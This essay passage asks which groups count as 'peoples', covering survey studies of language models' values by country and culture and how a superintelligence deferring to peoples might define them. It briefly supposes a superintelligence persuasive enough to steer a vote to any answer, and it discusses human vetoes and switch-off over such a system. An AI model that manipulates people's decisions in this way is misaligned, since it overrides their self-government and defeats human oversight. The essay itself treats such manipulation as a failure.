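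Some people belong to none of the groups that an ethnocultural definition recognises. In Bosnia's 1991 census, more than 5 per cent of the population called themselves Yugoslavs, and within a few years the country they identified with no longer existed. The Dayton constitution named Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as constituent peoples and reserved the three-member presidency for them, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination, but the restriction still applied at the 2022 general election.

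A strict ethnocultural definition also misses mixed populations that share a civic life. Tanzania has 23 groups on Fearon's list, more than any other country, and none is close to a majority. Yet Tanzanians share a language, Swahili, and a strong national identity, which their governments promoted after independence. Listing 23 peoples but no Tanzanian people would leave out the community in which most national decisions are made. The UNESCO criteria can avoid this mistake because they count a common territory, history and economic life as shared features. But a member of the Sukuma, Tanzania's largest ethnic group, would then belong to both the Sukuma and Tanzanian peoples.

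Belonging to two peoples does little harm when the right at stake is to use a language or practise a religion, since one person can exercise that right in both groups. It causes a problem when both peoples claim the right to decide the status of the same land. If the Avars voted to leave Dagestan and Dagestanis as a whole voted to keep it together, an Avar would belong to both peoples, and the definition would not determine which vote should count.

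## Countries or cultures: the groups used in research on AI values

Researchers who study the values of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have to choose which groups to count. They ask a model questions from an opinion survey and measure how closely its answers match those of a group of people. Most researchers group people by country because the large surveys sample by country. The World Values Survey, the most common source, usually questions at least 1,000 people in each country. A sample of that size gives a reasonable figure for Nigerians as a whole but includes only a handful of people from most of Nigeria's ethnic groups. In effect, these researchers use the territorial definition, though usually for practical reasons.

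### GlobalOpinionQA and what followed

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA, an early dataset for comparing a language model's answers with those of people in different countries. Of its 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers compared the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer with the probability that a model from Anthropic, their employer, assigned to it.

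The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a particular country would answer did change its answers, sometimes too much. About 31 per cent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42 per cent said it was acceptable. When the model answered as a Russian, it gave "unacceptable" 74 per cent and "acceptable" less than 1 per cent. According to a footnote, national averages hide "significant variability in opinions within a country" but are a necessary simplification.

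No single dataset has replaced GlobalOpinionQA. Some researchers still use its questions, while others have gone back to the World Values Survey, used a regional survey or collected new answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, also considers the user's language and the historical period. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, by Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), reused 72 of the questions with GPT-4o and found that the model's similarity scores depended on how the questions were asked. When the model could reason before answering, its similarity to Chinese respondents rose from 0.60 to 0.68, an increase as large as the gap between its scores for the United States and India when it answered directly.

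Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, tried to measure how much people within a country agree with one another. They compared ten models with World Values Survey respondents in five ethnically diverse countries, including Malaysia and Peru, and five less diverse ones, including Japan and Greece. On corruption, the models' shared answer matched the human consensus on 80 per cent of questions in the diverse countries and 88 per cent in the others, but the models agreed with one another more than the people did. The match with human consensus did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries on any topic. Because the study estimates one consensus per country, it can show that models exaggerate how much Malaysians agree, but not whether they represent Malays better than Chinese Malaysians.

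### How much does a person's country explain?

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared grouping people by country with other ways of grouping them. They used European Social Survey responses collected in 2023 and 2024 from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose it over the World Values Survey partly because that survey's questions and published results are probably in models' training data.

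The researchers chose 47 questions on subjects such as trust, inequality, gay rights and climate change. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek each question 20 times, in English, without telling the models to imitate anyone. They kept each model's most frequent answer to each question and dropped eight questions that some models had not answered.

Every respondent then received a score for how close their answers were to each model's, averaged across questions. On a question with five possible answers, a person one step away from the model scores 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians farthest away, a gap of 0.09. The gap was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.04 between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income.

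Sweden and Bulgaria also differ in wealth, education and religion, so the researchers reweighted each national sample to give them all a similar social make-up. The differences between countries hardly shrank. Country alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 per cent of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. That was about as much as, or more than, 15 other traits explained together, including education, occupation, religion and age. Country and these traits together explained between 27.8 and 42.8 per cent.

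The result also depended on the questions. In twenty-one of them, respondents say how similar they are to an imaginary person who holds some basic value. For most of the models, country explained much less on these than on the wider set of questions, and much less than the other traits did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set may largely capture a country's politics and media. Psychologists already disagreed about how much values depend on country. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units.

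The percentages measure closeness to the models rather than agreement among people, so two Swedes can be equally far from a model in opposite directions. The study also provides little information about peoples in the ethnocultural sense. Apart from migration background, its only ethnic variable is whether respondents feel part of their country's ethnic majority. In Slovakia, a Hungarian respondent and a Roma respondent could both answer no and be placed in the same category.

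Wightman and colleagues warn that reducing a country or culture to its majority's profile disregards minority perspectives, including those of people whom no standard category identifies. If 70 per cent of a country's population opposes adoption by gay couples, a model that matches the majority will always give the other 30 per cent an answer they reject. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) similarly notes that a model aligned to one aggregate set of values may seem helpful to one subgroup and offensive to another.

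The best argument for comparing countries is that they are large enough to measure. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) treats the country as an "empirically grounded comparative unit" after checking how answers to the World Values Survey vary. When it divided respondents by three traits at once, as many as 40 per cent of the subgroups had ten members or fewer. Finer groups may describe people better, but they soon become too small to study.

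### What a Nigerian average means

A national average probably hides more variation in Nigeria than in most of Europe. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an April 2026 audit by the independent researcher Jeripity Venkata, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. In one dilemma, the user felt nothing for the person their family had chosen as a spouse. In another, the user was an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home.

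Two other models rated the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit then subtracted each country's World Values Survey figure from the ratings, so a positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the country's population. The average gap was +0.76. It was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan, the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey figure. The audit attributes this to the models' outdated picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

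These figures need caution because the audit seems to mislabel the survey questions. It uses question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but in the survey's questionnaire that question is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Nigeria scores 1.00 on it and Japan 5.00, the two ends of the scale, so the question strongly affects both countries' results. Nigeria's score of exactly 1.00 is also suspicious. The audit describes it as the lowest average the question allows, which would require every Nigerian respondent to have given the same answer. More likely, the scale runs from the lowest-scoring country to the highest, in which case the size of each gap depends on which countries are included.

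The models' replies are better evidence than the gaps. Advice averaged about 3.8 for users who said they were from Nigeria and 4.2 for users who wrote in English and named no country, so mentioning Nigeria made the advice only a little less individualist.

Even a correct national average would be hard to interpret. The audit puts Nigeria at 1.94, which could mean that nearly everyone is close to 2, or that half the population is at 1 and the other half close to 3, in which case advice pitched at 2 would suit neither half. Nigeria has three large ethnic groups, the Hausa-Fulani, the Yoruba and the Ibo, and several hundred smaller ones, and its population is divided fairly evenly between Muslims and Christians. The audit has no data on any of these groups. If Biafra had won its war, there would now be separate averages for Biafrans and for the remaining Nigerians, even if everyone held the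 same views as they do today.

### Cultural communities as the unit

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, argue that developers should adapt AI systems to cultural communities, because a single universal standard ignores systematic differences between cultures. They add that adapting to each individual takes a lot of personal data, and that one person's preferences do not determine how to treat parents, neighbours or colleagues, because other people's expectations matter too.

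The Re3Culture dataset contains answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The researchers decided who belonged to a community by considering nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, length of residence, main language, family background and sense of cultural identity together. This is close to the UNESCO experts' test for a people, which also combined shared features with self-identification. It also leaves some cases unclear, since a Korean born and raised in Japan might not fit neatly into either the Korean or the Japanese sample.

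Substituting one community for another distorted the estimated values more than drawing a smaller random sample from the right community. Restricting the sample to one age group, region or ethnic group also distorted the estimates. The average difference between such groups within a culture was 0.306 on the researchers' measure, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. Models that imitated community members came closer to adults under 45 than to older adults and, in Singapore, closer to the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to smaller groups such as Eurasians.

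This is good evidence for asking a community's members instead of letting a model imitate them, but weaker evidence for grouping people by culture rather than by country, because all four communities are the populations of states. The Chinese sample covers several regions, but a proportional sample of 150 people from China would contain, on average, fewer than one Tibetan.

Yao and colleagues also found a problem that affects survey research whether it groups people by country or by culture. When they used each participant's answers to an abstract questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation, they were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. Participants ranked conformity above independence on law and social justice, but far below it on personal life choices.

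### Fixed stereotypes

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that it is a mistake to use any fixed label, such as nationality or ethnicity, as a stand-in for culture, because the label turns into a list of supposed facts like "Singaporeans value being on time". They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid but only the wink means something, a difference that a list of facts about eyelids would miss.

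The paper compares culture to a fractal, a shape that is equally intricate at every scale. If this is right, researchers who study Yoruba instead of Nigerians would still be stereotyping, only with a smaller group. The paper recommends that developers choose a narrow context that suits the system's purpose, work out what the user's own words imply, and check the results through ethnographic research with users. It reports no experiment, so how well this approach would work is unknown.

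Experimental evidence gives their worry some support. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, listing traits such as age, education, occupation and continent. The profiles brought five models' answers closer, on average, to the respondents' own. But for between 55 and 83 per cent of respondents, these five models' answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the respondents' own were. When respondents are compared with one another, the figure is about 50 per cent.

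Some of this flattening is unavoidable, because anyone who knows only a stranger's age, education and continent does best by guessing the typical answer. The format of the information also mattered. When GPT-5.1 read a simulated conversation that revealed the same profile over several turns, its figure fell from 81 to 32 per cent, although its answers matched the person's slightly less well.

### Opinions and the right to decide

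All of this research measures the opinions that models express, mostly in reply to multiple-choice questions or invented dilemmas. The choice of unit clearly changes the results, but the results don't show which unit has a right to decide. A group can have distinctive opinions without being a people. For example, Protestants and Muslims were far apart in the European data, but that doesn't imply that either group may choose the political status of the places where they live.

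A group can also be a people without having distinctive opinions. Norwegians and Swedes, for example, have similar views on many subjects, but this gives Sweden no claim to govern Norway.

Spaniards answered questions about trust, income differences and climate change in the European questionnaire. Even a model that predicted all their answers would not show whether Catalonia's votes on independence should count separately from the rest of Spain's.

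## Which definition a superintelligence that defers to peoples should use

A superintelligence that defers to peoples needs a rule for cases like Catalonia's, because it cannot accept a people's decision until it knows who makes up that people.

### What deference would require

The 1966 covenants list the main matters a people may decide for itself: its political status, its economic, social and cultural development, and its natural resources. With a superintelligence, a people would also have to decide how much of its life the system may run. Suppose the 10,000 people of Tuvalu vote against AI-run hospitals, and the system predicts that this will lead to five more deaths a year. A system that defers would tell them so, answer their questions and then accept the vote, rather than keep arguing until they gave in. If it were far more persuasive than any politician, it could lead them to almost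 any answer, and accepting an answer it had produced would not be deference.

No definition gives a people the right to decide everything. A vote to expel a minority, or to dam a river that another country depends on, takes away the rights of others, and the system could refuse to help without giving up its deference to peoples.

The system must also know whose answer counts as the people's. Governments usually speak for their populations, but China's government does not obviously speak for Tibetans, and some Chagossians dispute Olivier Bancoult's claim to speak for them. The best excuse for presuming that the Sahrawis consented to the EU's trade agreements was that nobody could ask them all, and a system that could ask each of them in private would not have that excuse.

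Asking people what they want matters even if a superintelligence could predict their answers. Suppose that in 1995, when Quebec's voters narrowly rejected sovereignty, a superintelligence had calculated that 52 per cent would have voted yes if they had better understood the economic effects. Acting on that calculation would have taken Quebec out of Canada based on a result that no Quebecer could check. Korinek and Balwit (2022) warn in *Aligned with Whom?* that even a perfect altruist becomes a dictator if the altruist misjudges what society wants and no democratic process can correct the mistake. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that knowing people's will requires observing voluntary actions whose effects those people understand, such as votes.

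### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for directing a superintelligence does rely on prediction. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that it should first carry out the wishes humanity would have "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become the kind of people we hope to be. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The system models the mind of every living person in as much detail as it needs.
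2. It estimates what each of them would want with more knowledge, more time to think, a character closer to the one they aspire to, and longer contact with other people.
3. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions agree. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm wish held by 10 per cent may outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.
4. It acts on what they agree about, and needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.
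5. Where they diverge, it leaves the options open. In a remark quoted on the reference page *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky says that in such cases the system should "not try to decide itself".

He considered the rules for weighing agreement provisional even before he finished the essay. He also meant the whole procedure as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace.

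Peoples play no part in this procedure. Yudkowsky remarked that the initial instructions would not mention whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine. When Germany annexed the region in 1871, German writers pointed to the language of most of its inhabitants, while French writers answered that the inhabitants wanted to be French. Yudkowsky's system would initially favor neither side, because the only group whose self-determination it protects is humankind.

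In a dispute over land, leaving options open favours whoever governs now. In Colony T, if better information did not bring the two sides together, the system would find no agreement, and T would stay out of N. The territorial definition gives the same result, although the procedure does not endorse that definition. There are about 500,000 Sahrawis, or roughly one in 16,000 of the people alive. They might still prevail if they cared greatly and everyone else hardly cared, but there are more than 70 times as many Moroccans, and many of them care a great deal.

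Yudkowsky admits that a majority might use the procedure badly, for example if four-fifths of humanity voted to shut out the other fifth. He still refuses to write a list of rights into the starting instructions, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. The long dispute over the meaning of one such right, that of peoples to govern themselves, supports his caution. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, suggests a safeguard. The extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors would decide only whether to accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the system would try again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. This may protect a small people, but it gives a veto to contributors who would probably come from only a few countries.

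Starting with all of humanity does not fully avoid the boundary problem either. Arbital defends counting exactly the people now alive, including small children and uncontacted tribes, as a simple line that most people could accept. A commenter on the page replies that someone could argue just as well for counting every human who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their present influence. Counting the dead would include the Sahrawis who fled in 1975 and have since died. The problem is still less serious for humanity than for peoples, because leaving out someone now alive is much harder to defend than leaving Alsace out of Germany.

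### Other proposals

Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. Social alignment can apply to a city, a company, a country, or the world. They think countries are the most important level for many questions because most laws originate there. This reason for grouping people by territory is practical, like the survey researchers', and does little to show which groups have a right to decide.

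They add that no general method can turn individual preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for a group, so a system should follow only the rankings the group broadly agrees on. Larger groups agree on less. Nearly everyone in T might prefer any peaceful outcome to a war, and a system could act on that. But they would not agree on whether to join N, and consulting the whole world would not produce agreement either.

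Konya and colleagues imagine recording the will of humanity in a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible feature of the future. An AI system that affects only one town would consult the rows for that town's residents, while one that affects everyone would consult every row. Konya and colleagues take no firm position on how to combine the rows. A people would be a set of rows in this table, but the entries do not show which sets of people may decide for themselves. Choosing the rows by who is affected has the same circularity as Goodin's principle.

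*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post by a researcher in evolutionary psychology, criticizes writers on alignment for often overlooking groups between the single user and the whole species. One reply proposes that AI systems obey "the relevant human authority" within the limits of human rights law. For a Kurd in Kirkuk, that authority could be the government in Baghdad or the regional government in Erbil, and the two disagree about who should govern the city.

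Some participants in online discussions would make self-determination the system's goal. In one version, the system never opposes a human will except to protect a few values that nearly everyone shares, so it would have prevented a massacre of Iraq's Kurds but left Saddam Hussein in power. That would have saved many lives, but the government that had been killing the Kurds would still have decided their political status. Since 2025, some people have also called for a "constitution for superintelligence", a short founding document that would not favour humans over animals or AI systems. Its drafters would still have to say which human groups may govern themselves, or leave the question to the system.

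Very little has been written about peoples and superintelligence. Writers on AI have discussed users, countries and humanity, while lawyers and philosophers of self-determination have assumed that governments, courts and voters make the decisions. Comparing the two definitions for a superintelligence therefore means applying old arguments to a new kind of decision-maker, so the conclusions are tentative.

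### Which reasons for the territorial definition survive

Ease of identification would matter less for a superintelligence than for human officials. An official with a map can say who lives in Kenya, but Kenya and the African Commission could not agree on whether the Endorois were a people. A superintelligence could keep track of millions of overlapping memberships, and it could probably reconstruct the 1974 population of Western Sahara better than the UN did. But more data would not show whether the Endorois, the Tugen or the Kalenjin are the people, because that disagreement is about which level of grouping should carry a right. People must also be able to check the answer, and hardly anyone could check a superintelligence's calculation of who is a Sahrawi, whereas anyone can check which side of a border a village is on.

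The strength of the argument that inherited borders prevent war depends on what the system can do. If it only gives advice, or if rival governments have systems of similar strength, the argument is as strong as ever, and moving a border could lead to killing like that after the partition of India. If the system could stop armies and militias, most of this danger would disappear. But wars have often decided which peoples got states, as when Bangladesh won independence and Biafra was defeated. A system that had prevented both wars would have had to decide who governed Dhaka and Enugu while the disputes continued, so keeping the peace would increase the need for a rule about which groups count as peoples.

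Predictability remains a good reason to use the territorial definition. People buy houses, learn languages and choose careers on the assumption that they know which country they will be living in. A superintelligence could make an ethnocultural definition more predictable by publishing a rule and applying it consistently, but people can change how they identify much faster than governments usually change borders.

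Strategic claims to be a people would probably become more common under the ethnocultural definition. Self-determination movements multiplied in the Soviet Union once organising became safer. If a superintelligence guaranteed every recognised people its choice, organising would be safe everywhere and the reward would be certain. The system might be good at detecting lies, but many of the new claims would be sincere, since people often come to feel an identity that benefits them. The territorial definition is open to manipulation too, because governments can bring in settlers or redraw provinces. The system could ignore any such changes made after it announced its rule, much as the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's redrawing of Mauritius just before independence.

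Another reason to use the territorial definition is that states are more likely to accept it. Governments accepted the 2007 Declaration on indigenous peoples only after it protected their territory. A government that expected a superintelligence to take away a province might sabotage it or build a rival, and avoiding such fights is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for counting everyone. This reason would disappear if the system were too strong to need anyone's permission, but a system that redrew borders against the will of nearly every government would hardly be deferring to humans.

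### Which reasons for the ethnocultural definition survive

A superintelligence could weaken the argument that some cultures need their own state, even though cultures would matter to their members as much as they do now. Margalit and Raz assume that certain groups cannot prosper or win respect without a state. If a superintelligence could provide teachers, books and interpreters in every living language, fewer groups would need one. Margalit and Raz also let the group judge its own case only because there is no impartial tribunal. If a superintelligence were impartial, and people had good reason to believe it was, it could be that tribunal, and Margalit and Raz's argument would no longer support deferring to the group.

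Stilz's argument is harder to answer. She objects to a well-run empire because its subjects have no part in making the institutions they benefit from. A superintelligence that gave every minority excellent schools and fair courts would be such an empire. Even if the Kurds had nothing left to fear from rule by others, they could still have a reason to want to govern themselves.

Letting an outsider decide who belongs to a group would be much more dangerous if the outsider were a superintelligence. When Kenya denied that the Endorois were distinct, they could complain to the African Commission, but nobody could overrule a superintelligence. To classify people accurately, it would also need records of their ancestry, language and loyalties. The Soviet Union's internal passports show how a government can misuse such records, and many Roma already avoid declaring their ethnicity. The system could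 rely instead on what people say about themselves and on whether the group accepts them. It would then have to intervene only in the hardest cases, when the two conflicted, as they did for Julia Martinez's daughters.

### Four rules

These reasons point in different directions, so it helps to compare complete rules on the same cases.

| Rule | Colony T | The Kurds | Western Sahara |
|---|---|---|---|
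| Territorial only | All of T decides, and it stays out of N | They vote as citizens of four states and have minority rights | All residents decide, so settlers outvote Sahrawis unless the rule uses an earlier population |
| Ethnocultural only | B decides for itself and joins N | They are probably one people and may choose a single state | Sahrawis decide, perhaps with related tribes in Morocco |
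| Territorial, with exceptions for proven domination | T stays whole unless its government dominates B | The answer depends on how each state treats them | Those who lived there before Morocco took control decide, with their descendants |
| Several memberships, each for different matters | B runs its own schools, and all of T decides on union with N | They share cultural institutions across four states | Residents run the towns, and Sahrawis decide the territory's status |

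#### Territorial only

Under the territorial definition, a superintelligence would defer to the populations of existing states and of territories the UN lists as non-self-governing, much as the General Assembly did. It could apply this definition with almost no judgments about anyone's identity, and most governments could accept it.

The most serious problem is that a powerful system could make the rule far harsher than it has been in practice. Groups that the law refused to recognise have sometimes escaped through rebellion or foreign help, as the Bengalis did in 1971. If a superintelligence prevented all wars and enforced every border, a permanent minority could leave only with the majority's consent. A defender can reply that the system would also prevent massacres and blockades, which have given such groups their most urgent reasons to leave, and that states could still agree to a separation,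 as Denmark has agreed that Greenland may choose one. This is a good reply for people whose main concern is safety, but it doesn't help a group that is safe and wants to govern itself.

#### Ethnocultural only

Under an ethnocultural definition, the system would defer to every group with shared features and a will to be a people. The Kurds would do better than under any other definition, but the system would have to decide whether Kurmanji and Sorani speakers are one people or two.

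The ethnocultural definition's main defect appears wherever two peoples share the same land. If 50,000 members of A live in T's border district, both A and B have a right to decide their status, but the district can belong to only one country. The system would have to pick a winner or divide the district street by street, and either way it would be making the decision itself. It would face the same choice among Kurds, Arabs and Turkmens in Kirkuk. Supporters could answer that peoples need not govern land, and that each could run its members' schools, family law and cultural life wherever they lived. This would work well for the Roma, but some other rule would still have to settle the status of the land.

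#### Territorial by default, with exceptions for domination

This rule resembles Buchanan's theory and the conditions that the African Commission set out in the Katanga case. The population of a state or colony decides unless someone proves that the government dominates part of it. The system could handle a claim in five steps:

1. People connected with a defined area complain of domination.
2. The system gathers evidence on a published list of wrongs, such as mass killing, expulsion, persistent exclusion from government, breaking an autonomy agreement, or bringing in settlers to outvote the inhabitants.
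3. It publishes the evidence, and a human court rules on it.
4. The government gets a fixed period to stop the abuse or grant autonomy.
5. If it does not, everyone in the area may vote on its status, including people whom the government expelled but not settlers it brought in to change the result.

In T nothing suggests domination, so the whole colony's vote stands. If T's government later banned B's language and barred its members from office, the border district would hold its own vote. On the earlier figures, about 81 per cent would choose N if the district's A members voted like the rest of A. The 45,000 A members who voted no would lose, but the vote would have included them.

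For the Kurds, the answer would depend on the state and the date. Iraq's government killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988, many of them with poison gas, and Iraqi Kurds would then have had an overwhelming case. By the time of their 2017 referendum, they had an autonomous region and a Kurd was president of Iraq, so their case would have been much weaker. In Western Sahara, the default already treats the territory as separate from Morocco. The exception affects only who votes, and the resulting people is much the same as in the 2024 EU judgment.

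Critics could object that groups might provoke repression to qualify. An armed movement could attack the police, wait for the army to retaliate against civilians, and present the deaths as evidence. Judging a government's conduct over many years, and offering autonomy before independence, can reduce this incentive but not remove it. A government can avoid the exception by refraining from violence. The rule also doesn't help groups with a decent government that they never chose, which is the case Patten raises with New Caledonia. New Caledonia would still qualify because it is on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories, but Scotland would need London's agreement to become independent.

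The rule suits a superintelligence well in one respect, because a system that could examine satellite images, budgets and thousands of testimonies would probably be much better than any existing court at judging whether a state is oppressing part of its population. Buchanan's critics worry that nobody can judge this reliably. Others could also check the system's findings more easily than a finding about who belongs to a culture, because they could verify physical evidence such as a mass grave.

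#### Several memberships, each for different matters

Under the last rule, a person could belong to several peoples at once, and the system would defer to each on its own affairs. A Kurd in Diyarbakır would vote with other Kurds on Kurdish schoolbooks and with Turkish citizens on Turkey's taxes. Estonia set a precedent with a 1925 law that let minorities set up councils to run schools and tax their members, which the German and Jewish communities did. The Badinter Commission also suggested that Serbs in Bosnia might hold Serbian nationality while living there. Keeping track of such arrangements for billions of people would be hard for governments but presumably easy for a superintelligence.

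This is difficult because someone must decide which group gets which matter, and political status, the subject of most of these disputes, is hard to divide. T cannot be both inside N and outside it. In Western Sahara, Sahrawis might decide the territory's status while all residents decide local matters, but Morocco would dispute that division as strongly as it disputes the voter list. On the rough figures the EU court used, a compromise vote of all residents and all Sahrawis abroad would include 875,000 people, of whom 500,000, or 57 per cent, would be Sahrawis. Morocco would have a reason to reject it because it would probably lose, and Polisario because the settlers would help to decide.

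Defenders can reply that status becomes less important once matters are divided. If B's members in T and N had joint schools, an open border and the right to work on either side, fewer of them might care which government collected their taxes. This seems right for many minorities and is a reason to use the rule as widely as possible. But the question of status still needs another rule, and the territorial default with exceptions seems the best of the three available. The combination would give the Kurds less than many of them want, since it offers no single Kurdish state unless the four governments agree or each of them is guilty of domination. It would serve the Sahrawis well. The Chagossians would probably get a vote because Britain expelled them, although any territory lost would be Mauritius's, and Mauritius did not expel them.

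### Should the system choose at all?

If a superintelligence instead left the definition to humans, which looks more deferential, it would still have to choose which humans decide. A worldwide vote would give more than a third of the votes to India and China, whose governments both face separatist movements. A vote of governments would give Tuvalu as much say as India, and governments have protected existing states whenever the question has come before them. A vote of peoples would require a list of peoples. Jennings's objection therefore also applies to the choice of who defines "a people". Yudkowsky makes the same point about his own scheme when he writes that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

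The system can avoid many of these choices by looking for cases where the definition does not affect the answer. Greenlanders are a people under both definitions, and Denmark has agreed to let them decide, so the system could defer to them without choosing a definition. It could also accept an outcome for another territory if a worldwide vote, a vote of governments and the inhabitants themselves all favoured it. The cases of the Kurds, Tibetans and Sahrawis would remain in dispute.

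In disputed cases, Yudkowsky's principle that preventing something needs less agreement than bringing it about would be useful. The system could hold that it does not know who should govern Western Sahara and still refuse to help move in more settlers, since that would change the electorate before anyone had decided who belonged to it. For similar reasons it could protect the 1974 census, keep the refugees' claims from lapsing, and help keep threatened languages in use. This would not be neutral, because Morocco would go on governing most of the territory, and people have already died in the camps waiting for a vote. A fixed date for reviewing each case would limit the harm of delay, but the system would still need a way to decide what to do when the date came.

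Humans could also keep a veto. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He thinks programmers may switch such a system off but not steer it. Under the third rule, a court could likewise approve or reject a finding of domination without rewriting it. But judges might reject good outcomes. In an example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks reject a good future because it has too few glorious deaths in battle. A panel of government appointees might reject a sound finding because their own states faced unrest in some provinces. The General Assembly never listed the Soviet republics, partly for this reason. Judges drawn by lot from many countries would have less at stake, though many would still share their governments' view of their own borders.

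People should be able to change whatever rule the system starts with. Yudkowsky rejects having the system grant each individual's wishes separately, because individuals could then never rewrite the rules for how their wishes interact, whereas a collective scheme could later be replaced by an individual one. A fixed list of peoples, each with a veto over any change to its own status, would have the same problem. The starting rule should also avoid steps that are hard to reverse. That favours keeping existing borders at first, since families who flee across a new frontier rarely all return. It also favours giving cultural groups their schools and institutions immediately, because a community that stops teaching its language to its children may be unable to revive it by the time anyone decides whether it is a people.
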